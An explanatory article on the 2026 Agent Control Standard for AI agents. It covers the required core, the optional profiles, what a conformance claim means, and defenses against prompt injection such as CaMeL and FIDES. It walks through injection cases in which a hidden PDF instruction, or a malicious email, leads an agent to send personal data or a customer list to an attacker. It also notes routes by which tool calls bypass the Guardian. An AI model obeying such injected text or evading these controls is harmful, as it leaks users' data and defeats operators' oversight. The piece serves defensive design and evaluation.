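# What it means to comply with an AI agent safety standard whose strongest protections are optional

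## What a claim of conformance says

A technical standard sets requirements for a kind of product, and a claim of conformance is a statement that a particular product meets them. In 2026 several groups published standards for controlling AI agents, systems in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Some of these standards, including the Agent Control Standard of May 2026, require a small core of features in every product and leave stronger protections optional. A supplier can therefore truthfully claim conformance for a product that lacks, for example, signed records of what the agent did. How much that matters to a buyer depends on how agents cause harm.

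### From a request to an effect

A language model by itself produces text. In an agent, some of that text is a structured request to use a tool, known as a tool call, which ordinary software around the model carries out. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for products that police agents' actions, gives a typical office example. A user asks an assistant to summarize third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team. The model requests a database query, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model then requests an email with a given recipient and body. The tools run with credentials the user has delegated, so the calls carry the user's own authority.

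A tool call returns an output to the model, but it can also affect the world, such as by sending an email or deleting a record. A filter can catch a bad sentence in a chatbot's answer before anyone reads it, but nobody can recall an email that has reached a stranger. Log-based monitoring comes too late to prevent such effects, and live human review is hard to sustain because agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute.

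*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes the usual mechanism for checking a tool call before it runs, called a hook. Just before an action, the agent's host software pauses and passes the details (which tool, with what arguments, on whose behalf, after what earlier steps) to a separate component, the Guardian, which allows, blocks or changes the action. The earlier steps matter because an agent may have permission both to read customer records and to send email. A Guardian that checks each call alone will allow both, even when the agent reads the records and then emails them to an outside address. Errico's rule for this case blocks email to outside domains once the session has accessed personal data.

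### Prompt injection and excessive permissions

The check has to sit outside the model because attackers can influence what the model does. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In the direct form, an attacker types it into the conversation, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions and export the customer database. The indirect form is harder to notice. In Errico's example, an uploaded PDF contains text, hidden from the user, that says the document review is complete and tells the agent to send a summary, including personal data, to an address the attacker controls.

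The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent can do. OWASP, a community project that publishes guidance on software security, calls it "excessive agency" when an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a personal assistant that summarizes incoming mail. It only needs to read messages, but the plug-in its developer chose can also send them. When the model follows an instruction in a malicious email, the agent searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. The attack would fail if the plug-in could only read mail, if the credentials only permitted reading, or if the user had to press "send" on every message.

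OWASP puts logging and rate limits in a separate group because they can limit the damage from excessive agency but do not prevent it. This distinction matters for agent standards because several of the optional protections are forms of record-keeping. A signed record of the forwarded mail is valuable to an investigator, but it does not stop the mail from being sent.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first and excessive agency third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of ten risks for applications built on language models. Excessive agency ranked sixth in the 2025 edition. In the project's announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the record of real incidents agree most clearly. Zenity supports the project and has an interest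 in the subject, but the new edition drew on thousands of incidents as well as expert opinion.

### Conformance, compliance and assurance

Suppliers use "conformity" and "compliance" loosely, and the official vocabulary offers limited help. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international list of terms for the field, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, but expressly leaves both words undefined.

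Conformance means meeting the requirements of a named standard, at a named version and level. Compliance means meeting an obligation under a law, contract or policy, whether or not that obligation refers to a standard. DQS's *What does compliance mean*, an explainer from a certification company, describes much the same usage in ISO's management standards, where compliance concerns legal and contractual duties. A product may conform to a standard that requires less than the law does, and a company may satisfy its contracts with a product that conforms to no standard. Errico calls products that meet the AARM requirements "AARM-compliant", which is a claim of conformance under these definitions.

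Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has the protection claimed for it. *Security Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects several official definitions. The most demanding requires functions that perform correctly, with enough protection against accidents and enough resistance to people who deliberately try to get around them. A claim of conformance may be evidence towards assurance, but according to a note in ISO's vocabulary, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, a statement of conformity does not by itself give the buyer any contractual or legal guarantee.

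### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The strength of a conformance claim depends mostly on the capitalized words MUST, SHOULD and MAY. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), a short memo for internet engineers known as RFC 2119, gives the standard definitions of what each word commits an implementer to.

MUST marks an absolute requirement. Under AARM, a product MUST intercept actions before they execute and be able to block them, so a product that only logs actions cannot conform.

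In Bradner's memo, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, after understanding and weighing the consequences. Under AARM, a product SHOULD support narrow credentials for each action, such as a read-only credential for a database query. Errico allows suppliers to omit such items if they document the justification, which Bradner's memo does not require. A supplier that does so can call its product AARM-compliant even if the product's agents hold far broader credentials than they need.

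MAY marks a free choice. In a draft of the *Agent Control Standard*, a Guardian MAY refuse to work with an agent that does not support a protection the Guardian's policy relies on. Another Guardian can accept the same agent, and both Guardians conform.

A MUST can also appear in an optional part of a standard. The same draft has an option for provenance, a record of where data came from and what it was derived from. Only suppliers who claim that option MUST record the origin of data. A reader can therefore learn little about what every conforming product contains by counting the MUSTs in a document.

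Bradner told authors to use these imperatives sparingly, only where products need them to work together or where they limit behavior that could cause harm. Narrow credentials plainly limit harm, so that advice allows a MUST, and AARM's SHOULD is a choice. Bradner also warned that skipping a recommendation may have very subtle effects on security and that most implementers will have missed the discussions behind it, so the person deciding whether to skip a SHOULD often knows too little to weigh its purpose.

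### Levels, profiles and single options

Standards can vary in structure as well as in wording. *Variability in Specifications* (Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal, 2005), a note from the web standards body W3C, catalogues the ways two products can differ while both conform to one specification.

Levels are ordered, and each includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines use levels of this kind. A buyer who knows a product's level knows the minimum requirements it meets.

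In the Agent Control Standard, a profile is a named bundle of requirements that a supplier can claim on top of the core. Profiles need not build on one another, so a product may have the bundle for signatures but not the one for provenance. W3C calls separate functional bundles "modules" and uses "profile" for a subset cut to suit a group of users, such as the version of a graphics format meant for mobile phones. *Conformance Profiles v0.1*, from an agent specification called MCEP, describes three "profiles", each of which strictly contains the one before. These are levels, but a buyer has to read the definitions to find that out.

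The smallest unit of variation is a single optional feature. Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal suggest naming such a feature if a buyer would probably want to know, at the time of purchase, whether the product has it. Narrow credentials would surely pass this test. But a feature that appears only as a SHOULD in the middle of a long document has no name for the buyer to ask for.

Levels work better than independent profiles if the aim is a label that people can understand. A standard with five levels allows five kinds of conforming product, while a core with five independent profiles allows 2⁵, or 32, all of which can carry the standard's name.

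W3C's editors thought that dividing up a specification too large for most implementers could let more products work together. They considered variation dangerous only when it went beyond what this purpose needed. The argument applies only partly to security, because a missing security feature may show no sign until an attack succeeds, whereas a user whose browser lacks part of a graphics format sees a broken picture and knows something is missing.

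### How much protection, and who checked

A claim of conformance can be strong or weak both in how much protection the standard requires at the level or profile claimed and in how thoroughly anyone has checked that the product delivers it. Readers often mistake strength in one for strength in the other. *Assurance and Trustworthiness*, an online repost of a passage from NIST's security guidance, treats both as components of trustworthiness. It uses "functionality" for the protective features and "assurance" for the confidence that those features are correctly built and working as intended.

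ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of conformance assessor. A first party is the supplier, a second party is the buyer or someone acting for users, and a third party is a body that is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in the product. The category depends on who controls the work, so if a supplier hires an outside consultant to audit its product on its behalf, the audit is still a first-party assessment. A supplier's own claim of conformance is a self-declaration, and a claim that an independent body confirms is a third-party certification.

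The table shows four imaginary Guardian products.

| | Supplier's word only | Independent body has tested the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Core only** | Said to block forbidden tool calls | Shown to block forbidden tool calls; nobody looked at how broad the agent's credentials are |
| **Core plus stronger protections** | Said to block calls, narrow credentials and sign records | Shown to do all of this |

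The product at top right has a real certificate for a small amount of protection. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) give the example of a coffee pot in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer. If the standard covers the cord but not the heating element, a buyer can't learn from the test whether the pot is electrically safe, however competent the laboratory. The product at bottom left may be safer in practice, but its buyer has little evidence of that. Moving a product to the right takes testing, while moving it down takes engineering, so a buyer who asks only whether it is "certified" is asking only about the testing.

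Conformance testing also requires definite criteria, and NIST's material on the subject notes that no testing is possible if a standard does not specify them. A laboratory can test whether the Guardian blocks a forbidden call, but it cannot test a claim as general as "the agent is trustworthy."

### Two readings of a small core, and a test for theater

There are two ways to read a standard that asks little of everyone and offers more as an option.

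On the favorable reading, a modest core brings some protection to many more products. Fogel, whose employer Pillar Security is a founding contributor to the Agent Control Standard, presents the standard as one that can be adopted in layers, so a simple coding tool can implement only the core. The *Agent Control Standard* draft gives a similar reason, that a useful subset can ship quickly in a small product. If that coding tool would otherwise have had no checks, its users are better off.

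On the unfavorable reading, the core lets weak products carry a name that implies strong protection. Buyers hear the name of the standard but seldom the list of profiles. Errico worries about this "category dilution" and reserves the term "AARM-compliant" for products that satisfy every MUST. That protects the name only as far as the MUSTs extend, and AARM's MUSTs do not require narrow credentials.

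The disagreement depends on two questions of fact that the text of a standard can't answer. The first is what suppliers would have built without the easy option. The core does good if it attracts products that would otherwise have no protection, but does harm if it gives other suppliers an excuse to stop early. The second is whether buyers can tell the products apart.

Compliance theater is activity that earns a claim of compliance without a matching reduction in risk. This can be tested. A tester first specifies the exact claim and the harm that a buyer would reasonably take it to cover. The tester then runs the same agent against the same attacks, with and without the product, in the configuration the claim describes, and compares the harm.

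Suppose a tester sends OWASP's email assistant a hundred malicious messages, and it forwards private mail forty times. If adding a Guardian that blocks mail to unknown addresses reduces the count to two, the test supports a claim that the product prevents such leaks. With a Guardian that records every forwarded message but stops none, the count stays at forty, and the same claim is unfounded. If the second Guardian's supplier had claimed only that owners could discover leaks afterwards, the tester should instead check whether the records are complete, and the product might well pass.

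The tester should also look for ways around the check. The site of the *Runtime Control Standard*, another standard for agents, calls governance "theater" wherever agents can reach their tools without going through the control point. An engineer can test for this in an afternoon by trying to call the tool through another route.

A supplier can follow a standard in good faith, pass every test in it, and still produce theater if buyers think the claim covers a risk that the required features don't address. A product that implements only the core is not theater if its supplier describes it that way and it does what the core promises, even if the core promises little. If nobody has run the comparison, the claim is unproven.

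## What the Agent Control Standard requires and what it leaves optional

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) specifies the messages that pass between an agent's host software and a Guardian. It defines when the host must report what the agent is doing, what each report contains and which responses the Guardian can send. ACS-Core is compulsory, and six profiles are optional.

### Origins and versions

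ACS began at the security company Zenity, and version 0.1.0 became public on 27 May 2026 at an agent security summit in San Francisco. Michael Bargury of Zenity co-created it and coordinates the work with Rock Lambros, who directs AI standards and governance there. Pillar Security, Fogel's employer, was a founding contributor. According to the Agent Control Standard launch announcement, no single company owns or controls the specification, and anyone may use it under the MIT license. *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (Montenegro, 2026) still calls it vendor-led, although Montenegro, a Futurum Group analyst, had supplied a favorable quotation for the launch. Zenity and Pillar both sell runtime controls for agents and gain if many agents support one interface, so they have a reason to keep the core easy to adopt.

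On 2 September 2026, OWASP announced the donation of the Agent Control Standard (ACS) to its GenAI Security Project. OWASP already published guidance on how agents fail, and ACS extends that work to enforcement while an agent runs. The announcement mentions no new version. A July 2026 copy of the ACS roadmap labels version 0.1 a public preview and lists a sample Guardian for version 1 and the mapping of component inventories to existing formats for version 2. The 0.1.0 text already has working drafts of those mappings, so the roadmap is probably the older document.

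Microsoft published an Agent Control Specification six days after the launch; it has the same initials and is a different thing.

### Which text counts as version 0.1.0

The requirements for a conforming deployment changed around the time of the launch. A draft of the *Agent Control Standard* conformance text dates from early May 2026 and was part of a pull request, a proposed change that other contributors review before the project adopts it. The review of a later pull request shows that the project's main text differed from that draft by mid-June. That pull request, *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026), proposed connectors between a Guardian and three existing agent products. The requirements below come from the May draft unless a sentence names the June text.

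The June text is stricter than the May draft about protecting messages. Under the May draft, a deployment could use HMAC-SHA256, a checksum that only someone with a shared secret key can compute, or rely on an encrypted connection, but the core required neither. The June text makes the keyed checksum a MUST in the core, even when the connection is encrypted. It also requires the host to wait for the Guardian's decision and apply it before the action runs.

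A further proposal from June, pull request 21, would loosen the core by changing three of its MUSTs to SHOULDs. Developers who built to the May draft and those who built to the June text would both cite version 0.1.0, so a claim of conformance should give the date of the text as well as the version number.

### Opening a session

Before the model in a coding tool does anything, the tool and the Guardian have to agree on terms in an exchange called the handshake. The tool sends a ClientHello message listing the profiles it supports, and the Guardian replies with a ServerHello listing the profiles it accepts. In bar-capsule's implementation, the reply also covers how far off a message's timestamp may be and what the tool should do if no decision arrives. If the two sides use incompatible versions of ACS, the Guardian returns an error.

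Requests then follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a common convention for calling a function in another program by sending it a short structured text. ACS requires four additional fields in every request: a unique identifier, a timestamp, the ACS version, and metadata identifying the agent and the session.

The format is exact, and errors in it are easy to miss. bar-capsule's first connectors put these fields in the wrong part of the message and wrote the time as a count of milliseconds, where the published schema has a date. All 40 automated tests still passed because the example Guardian receiving the messages had matching mistakes. Lambros reviewed the code and pointed out that any Guardian that checked messages against the schema would reject every request. bar-capsule then corrected the messages and added tests that use the schema itself.

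### Six required hooks and nine recommended ones

The host must report at six points, or hooks, in a session: the start of the session, the user's message (or whatever else triggered the agent), the request to use a tool, the tool's result, the agent's response, and the end of the session. In the coding tool's case, the Guardian can save the folder by refusing the tool request, before the deletion happens. Once the result arrives, a refusal can only withhold the output from the model.

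Nine more hooks are SHOULDs. They cover

- the start and end of each turn in the conversation;
- the moments before and after the host condenses a long conversation to save space;
- the start and end of a sub-agent, a further agent that takes over part of the job;
- the retrieval of documents or other knowledge;
- reading from and writing to the agent's stored memory.

The host should implement these "when the harness can observe the corresponding event" (the harness is the host software). The handshake determines which ones a session uses. If a host leaves them out, an agent can store a false instruction in its memory and the Guardian will get no report of that step.

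The project's own descriptions do not clearly separate required hooks from optional ones. The Agent Control Standard announcement lists storing a memory and invoking a sub-agent among the events that trigger a hook, but does not mention that a conforming host may omit both hooks. Fogel describes hooks across "the full lifecycle". An overview page in the May pull request calls ACS-Core the mandatory baseline and counts 16 hooks in it, although a conforming host needs only six of them.

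The tool-request hook can make up for some of the missing hooks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an event for the start of a sub-agent but doesn't let outside software block it. But Claude Code starts sub-agents through a tool called Task, and tool calls pass through the tool-request hook, which is required. bar-capsule's example Guardian therefore refuses Task calls unless the operator has opted in.

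### Five decisions

The Guardian can allow an action, deny it, modify it, ask about it or defer it. ACS-Core requires support for all five decisions, although the launch announcement lists only the first three. Every decision except "allow" must include reasoning. A "modify" must also include the changes, and "ask" and "defer" each require additional details. In the disk-space case, the Guardian might allow the deletion of a temporary folder, deny the deletion of the developer's home directory, or modify the command so that it only lists what it would have deleted.

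A modification has an effect only if the host runs the modified version. At first, bar-capsule's connector for NVIDIA's agent toolkit wrote the new arguments where the toolkit did not use them when making the call. A Guardian could replace a deletion command with a harmless one, and the toolkit would still run the deletion. The existing tests missed this, and bar-capsule found the fault only when it ran the connector with an agent driven by a real language model. "Modify" is one of the three items that pull request 21 would reduce to a SHOULD.

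Under the June text, the default is to proceed with the action if the Guardian has crashed or its answer never arrives. Bar-capsule's connectors write an audit entry whenever this happens. The installation scripts for Claude Code and Cursor choose the opposite setting for hooks that can stop an action, such as the tool request, so a missing decision there blocks the action.

ACS-Core specifies how a Guardian receives a question about an action and returns its answer. It doesn't require the Guardian to forbid any particular action, so whoever runs the Guardian sets that policy.

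### The session record and the remaining core items

ACS-Core requires a record of the session to which new entries can only be added at the end. A hash protects the order and contents of the entries. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, here computed with the standard function SHA-256, and any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In bar-capsule's implementation, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

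hₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

The sign ‖ means the two pieces of data are joined end to end. If someone alters entry 3 in a record of 50 entries, h₃ and every later hash up to h₅₀ change. The Guardian sends the latest hash back with its response, so anyone who has kept a copy of h₅₀ can recompute the chain and see that the record no longer matches.

The hash protects only what the entries contain. The core requires each entry to describe the step, but only recommends (SHOULD) a fingerprint of the request's full content. A statement of the session's purpose, called an Intent, is also optional unless the Guardian bases its decisions on intent.

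Replay protection is meant to stop an attacker from resending a captured valid message. A Guardian MUST reject such repeats, using the identifier and timestamp on each request. bar-capsule's Guardian rejects a request if it has already received the identifier in the same session or, by default, if the timestamp is more than five minutes off. An early version of the NVIDIA connector computed the identifier from the tool's name and arguments, so when an agent asked twice for the same list of files, the Guardian treated the second request as an attack.

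The core's liveness check, a message called `system/ping`, lets the host find out whether the Guardian is running. The core also requires ACS wrappers for messages in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data.

Pull request 21 would make both the ping and the wrapping of MCP messages SHOULDs. bar-capsule's first connectors had neither, and Lambros advised adopting the proposal first because otherwise the examples would be "claiming conformance against a floor it doesn't meet". bar-capsule then added the ping, but still wrapped MCP messages only partially. Its documentation describes passing the 48 core tests as showing the "ACS-Core baseline minus full Wrapped MCP". A deployment with that gap does not conform to the June text, even if it passes all 48 tests.

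### The six optional profiles

The core of the May draft of the *Agent Control Standard* omits "field-level Provenance objects, Trace event emission, AgBOM, cryptographic signatures" and `request_hash`, the fingerprint of each request. Each belongs to an optional profile.

**ACS-Trace** sends reports of the agent's steps to the monitoring systems that security teams already use. A deployment that claims ACS-Trace MUST issue an event for every ACS step it supports, in OpenTelemetry format, OCSF format or both. It MUST also report the Guardian's decisions and pass on any information about where data came from. Reporting must not delay enforcement. The draft describes the profile as required for deployments that need to monitor products from several vendors or feed a central security log. Because only supported steps must be reported, a host without memory hooks can claim ACS-Trace and never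 report a change to the agent's memory.

**ACS-Inspect** adds an Agent Bill of Materials (AgBOM), an inventory of the agent's components, including its models, tools, MCP servers, knowledge sources and memory stores. The host MUST send this inventory once per session, before any step that involves content. The Guardian MUST write it into the session record and be able to convert it to at least one of three standard inventory formats. Each tool's entry lists what the tool can do, such as deleting files, so a Guardian can reject an agent that contains a banned component. A deployment needs this profile if its Guardian's policy depends on which components an agent has.

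**ACS-Inspect-Dynamic** extends ACS-Inspect to changes made during a session. The host MUST report every component it adds, removes or updates, and these changes MUST go into the session record. The profile is for agents that swap models, tools or servers while they run. An agent that makes such changes under plain ACS-Inspect without reporting them does not conform to ACS-Inspect for that session, so a product's conformance can vary from one session to the next.

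**ACS-Provenance** attaches a record of origin to individual pieces of data. Each labeled field MUST have an identifier, an origin and, where applicable, a list of the data it was derived from. A supplier may add a trust rating, but in version 0.1 the Guardian usually works out trust from the origin and its own policy. The draft calls for this profile in deployments whose Guardians decide by tracking how information flows. It names two such methods, FIDES and CaMeL, along with the approach of AARM, a fellow specification of the *Agent Control Standard*.

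**ACS-Crypto** adds digital signatures, and the draft recommends it to those who need more than a shared secret. With a shared-secret checksum, the host and the Guardian hold the same key, so either could have produced a given message. With a digital signature, only the holder of the private key can sign, and others can check the signature. A deployment MUST support ML-DSA-65, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, and SHOULD support a second method as a backup. The profile's text has no separate rule that the deployment must sign every message with ML-DSA-65, so the method is mandatory to implement, which is a weaker requirement than mandatory to use.

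**ACS-Audit** requires every entry in the session record to contain `request_hash`, a fingerprint of what the host asked the Guardian to approve. The core only recommends this. ACS-Audit is for deployments where the chain of hashes has to cover the content of requests. In the disk-space example, the record would be tied to the exact folder named in the command, as well as to the fact that the agent made a tool call.

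The conditions for claiming these profiles mostly depend on the deployment's own policy. For example, ACS-Inspect is required for a Guardian whose rules mention components, but the requirement doesn't apply if the operator writes no such rules, even if the agent's components are the main source of risk.

ACS allows 48 kinds of conforming deployment (2⁴ × 3), because each of its four profiles can be present or absent and the inventory can be absent, fixed or dynamic. This count excludes differences in the nine recommended hooks.

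The public description of ACS fits only some of the 48. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page, agents must be inspectable (an enterprise can find out what an agent consists of), traceable (it can find out what the agent did and why) and instrumentable (it can control the agent while it runs). ACS-Core makes agents instrumentable and provides a session record that helps with tracing, but inspection is entirely optional. The overview page in the May pull request described every agent that implements ACS as having a dynamic inventory and issuing events in both monitoring formats. A deployment that implements only the core does neither, and ACS-Trace requires only one of the formats.

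### Two handshakes

In the May draft's examples of what different users might declare, a minimal coding tool's ClientHello lists only `acs-core`, while a "high-assurance" deployment lists the core and all six profiles.

| | Minimal coding tool | Deployment with every profile |
|---|---|---|
| **Hooks the host must have** | Six | The same six |
| **Events for monitoring systems** | None required | One for every supported step |
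| **Component inventory** | None required | At the start and after every change |
| **Origin of data** | None required | Recorded on labeled fields |
| **Protection of messages** | Keyed checksum, under the June text | Support for digital signatures as well |
| **What the session hash must cover** | A description of each step | The content of each request as well |

Both deployments conform to ACS. As the first row shows, none of the profiles makes the nine recommended hooks mandatory, so even the high-assurance deployment may omit the hooks for memory and sub-agents and still make the same conformance claim. A buyer who wants those hooks has to ask for them by name, because the list of profiles doesn't show whether a deployment includes them.

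Suppose a company connects both to a Guardian with a rule that text from outside web pages must never end up in a command. To enforce it, the Guardian needs a record of where the text came from. The high-assurance deployment supplies that information, but the coding tool does not declare the `acs-provenance` profile. Under the draft, the Guardian MAY reject the coding tool for this reason.

Because the standard uses the word MAY, the Guardian can also accept the coding tool and run the session without the information its rule depends on. The operator might prefer that to telling developers that their tool no longer works, and negotiated protections on the web have often been given up for the same reason. The handshake shows the Guardian that the profile is missing, but the operator's configuration determines whether the Guardian acts on it.

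### Why the authors chose layers

The layers let small products adopt ACS quickly. They also let a more capable deployment extend the core "without changing the wire format", according to the draft. A single Guardian can therefore work with both deployments in the table.

Fogel explains that an agent may start in a programmer's editor, call an MCP server, run on a build machine and write to an online business application. Each security vendor has built controls for its own part of that path, and those controls do not apply when the agent moves to the next part. A common interface solves this problem only if the products along the path adopt it. Fogel presents the standard's layers as a way for teams to "adopt only what they need". Fogel also compares the standard to OpenTelemetry, which gave software from many vendors a common way to report on its own operation.

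bar-capsule's experience with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, gives some support to this reasoning. Cursor does not expose all the information that ACS requires in a report about a sub-agent. The first connector filled the gaps with invented identifiers and hashes, which satisfied the schema but carried no real information. bar-capsule later replaced most of these with real data and dropped the report that a sub-agent had ended, reasoning that a made-up hash was worse than no report. If that hook had been a MUST, suppliers in the same position would have had to give up their compliance claim or keep inventing values. Making the hook conditional on what the host can observe avoids that choice.

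The argument is weaker for protections that don't depend on the host's design. The `request_hash` is a fingerprint of a message the Guardian has already received, and computing it takes one more call to a function the core already uses. Message protection is similar. It was optional in May and compulsory by June, and bar-capsule, working with an AI coding assistant, added it to all three connectors within days of Lambros's review. The draft explains why ACS has profiles, but not why any particular protection belongs in one.

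Keeping the required core small helps only if companies adopt the standard, and Montenegro doubts that they will. The companies that run the large agent platforms use their own catalogs and controls to keep customers, so they have little reason to let a shared standard govern them. Montenegro would count it as evidence against this view if major agent frameworks, such as LangGraph or Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, shipped built-in ACS hooks by mid-2027.

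Montenegro's other objection applies to every combination of profiles. People usually authorize an agent to pursue a goal, and the agent works out the individual actions. The developer in the example asked for more disk space and never approved the deletion of a particular folder. ACS can show that the agent requested the deletion and that the Guardian allowed it, but no profile can supply the developer's missing approval.

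## What a core-only deployment can and cannot guarantee

The core of ACS provides its most important protection, a Guardian that can stop an action before it happens. No optional profile can do this by itself. ACS-Provenance gives the Guardian information that can distinguish an attack from ordinary work, and ACS-Inspect lets it reject an agent that contains a banned component. ACS-Trace, ACS-Audit and ACS-Crypto mostly improve the evidence that remains afterwards. A core-only deployment can therefore protect well against some threats while offering almost no defense against others.

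### Stopping an action before it runs

Tests by bar-capsule show what the core can achieve. In one, an agent in NVIDIA's toolkit tries to delete a file, the Guardian refuses, and the test checks that the file still exists. A log alone would have recorded the deletion without preventing it. In another, the Guardian takes a second to answer, and the connector fails the test if it finishes before then. Lambros had asked for tests that check the real effect because an earlier one passed whenever the code raised the right error, even if the action had gone ahead.

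The Guardian can evaluate only what the host sends it. When bar-capsule tested the NVIDIA connector with a real language model, it also found that every tool request reached the Guardian with an empty argument list. The Guardian could see that the agent was trying to run a command but not which command, and it allowed a destructive deletion, although the connector had sent its request at the right moment, waited for the answer and applied it. bar-capsule has since fixed the fault.

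Timing also limits what the core can guarantee. ACS lets a Guardian refuse the agent's response to the user, but all three of bar-capsule's connectors report that response too late for the Guardian to stop it. The documentation now marks this hook as observation-only. A Guardian behind these connectors can block an email containing customer data but not a chat reply with the same data.

### Actions that never reach the Guardian

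The conformance text in the May draft of the Agent Control Standard lists the points at which a host must report, but it does not require all access to the agent's tools to go through those points. The June text requires the host to wait for a decision and apply it, but that rule can only help with actions the host reports.

Coverage depends on the product around the agent. Claude Code and Cursor apply their hooks across the whole product. In NVIDIA's toolkit, the operator uses a configuration file to attach the Guardian to functions or groups of functions. An installation script can check that file for anything the operator forgot to attach. bar-capsule's documentation also warns about functions that a program registers at runtime.

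A hook also doesn't capture everything that happens after an approval. If the Guardian allows a command that starts another program, the hook reports the command but not every network connection the program later makes. Controlling those connections requires measures outside ACS, such as network rules or credentials that work only through the guarded route.

In *Identity Initial Overview and Big Picture*, a proposed ACS working document, evabenn (2026) warns that controls at a network gateway miss tool calls and sub-agents that never cross it. evabenn asks for enforcement at every tool call, with refusal as the default and an automated test to confirm it. bar-capsule replied that ACS already requires this, pointing to the rule that the host must wait for the decision and apply it. That answers the concern well for actions the host reports, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that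 the host reports them all.

### When the Guardian does not answer

The June text lets actions proceed without a decision by default, which also weakens the evidence. In bar-capsule, the connectors record these actions in their own logs, separate from the Guardian's hash-protected session record. An investigator who has only the Guardian's record could miss the actions that nobody checked.

The default also applies, as it does during an outage, when the Guardian rejects a request because its signature is invalid. bar-capsule's connectors treat the rejection as a missing decision, so the action can proceed unless the operator has chosen to block. The log now records the cause, so an operator can at least tell a rejected signature from a Guardian that is down.

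If agents block when the Guardian fails, every agent that depends on it stops. Operators will also want short timeouts. A reviewer of bar-capsule's code calculated that one-second checks before and after each of 20 tool calls would add 40 seconds to a task. Proceeding without the Guardian may be reasonable for a coding tool working on a disposable copy of some files, but it is hard to defend for an agent with access to customer records, because the agent would keep running without the Guardian's protection.

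None of the six profiles changes this default. A deployment can claim all of them and still let actions through when the Guardian does not respond, so a buyer has to ask about the setting separately.

### An injected instruction in an email

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to read the morning's mail and send a colleague, Priya, a summary of open orders. One message from a stranger contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent reads the customer database, then requests the email tool with the stranger's address as the recipient and the customer list as the body.

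With only the core, the Guardian can inspect the tool, the recipient, the body and the earlier steps that the host reported. That is enough to stop the attack. The Guardian could block all mail to outside addresses, or apply Errico's rule and block it once the session has accessed personal data. But both rules would also block the agent when the manager says, "Send Acme its order history at orders@acme.example," because that request uses the same tool to send customer data outside the company.

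A more careful Guardian could check whether the recipient's address appears in the manager's own message. This works for the Acme request but fails when the manager writes "reply to the customer who complained about delivery", because the right address is then in an outsider's email. The Guardian could ask the manager to decide, but Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or made the displayed action differ from the one that ran.

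Labels of origin give the Guardian something better to work with.

| Field | What the core shows | Origin in the attack | Origin in the Acme request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipient** | An outside address | The stranger's email | The manager's message |
| **Body** | Text with customer data | The customer database | The customer database |

The company could now write a rule that customer data may go only to an address that came from the manager or from the company's own record of that customer. The Guardian would block sending the data to the stranger and allow sending it to Acme. It would not have to judge whether an email's wording, which attackers control, looks like an attack.

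Labels this clean are hard to produce because, in an ordinary agent, one model reads everything and then writes the arguments of the tool call. Once the model has read the stranger's email, anything it writes may be influenced by it, including an address the manager supplied. Cautious labeling would mean marking every later field as partly derived from the stranger, and the rule would then block the Acme request too. ACS-Provenance does not require agents to be designed to keep trusted and untrusted material apart.

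### Evidence for defenses that use origin

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces such an agent, called CaMeL. A "privileged" language model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, before any untrusted text can influence the plan. A "quarantined" language model reads emails and other outside material but cannot use tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. Text in an email can change the value of a variable in the program but cannot add a step.

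For the sales manager's request, the program would fetch the mail, extract the open orders and send the result to Priya. It contains no step that reads the customer database, so the stranger's instruction has no effect on what the agent does.

Separation alone is not enough when the program has to take an address from an email, because the sender could supply a false one. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to a policy, a small Python function that returns "allow" or "deny". If only employees may read the customer list, the policy denies any call that would send it to an outside address, however the program got that address.

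*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that also labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness. FIDES can store an untrusted result in a variable that the planning model passes along without reading. This keeps the untrusted text out of the model's context, so the model's later decisions need not be labeled untrusted.

Both groups tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated settings such as office work and banking, with 629 tests that combine a task with an injected instruction. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, against 84% for an agent without the defense. It used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the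 benchmark's attacks. Costa and colleagues found that selectively hiding data, as FIDES does, let an agent complete a wider range of tasks securely.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) compares CaMeL with three simpler defenses: limiting the agent to the tools a task needs, marking untrusted text as untrusted, and repeating the user's request after that text. CaMeL was substantially more secure than all three, with a comparatively modest loss of completed tasks. The paper also studies CaMeL in multi-agent systems, where an injected instruction may reach both a database agent and the agent that coordinates the work. Each agent treats what it receives through its tools as untrusted data. According to the paper, the loss of completed tasks should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. This is plausible because CaMeL relies on a model to write a correct program before it has seen the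 data.

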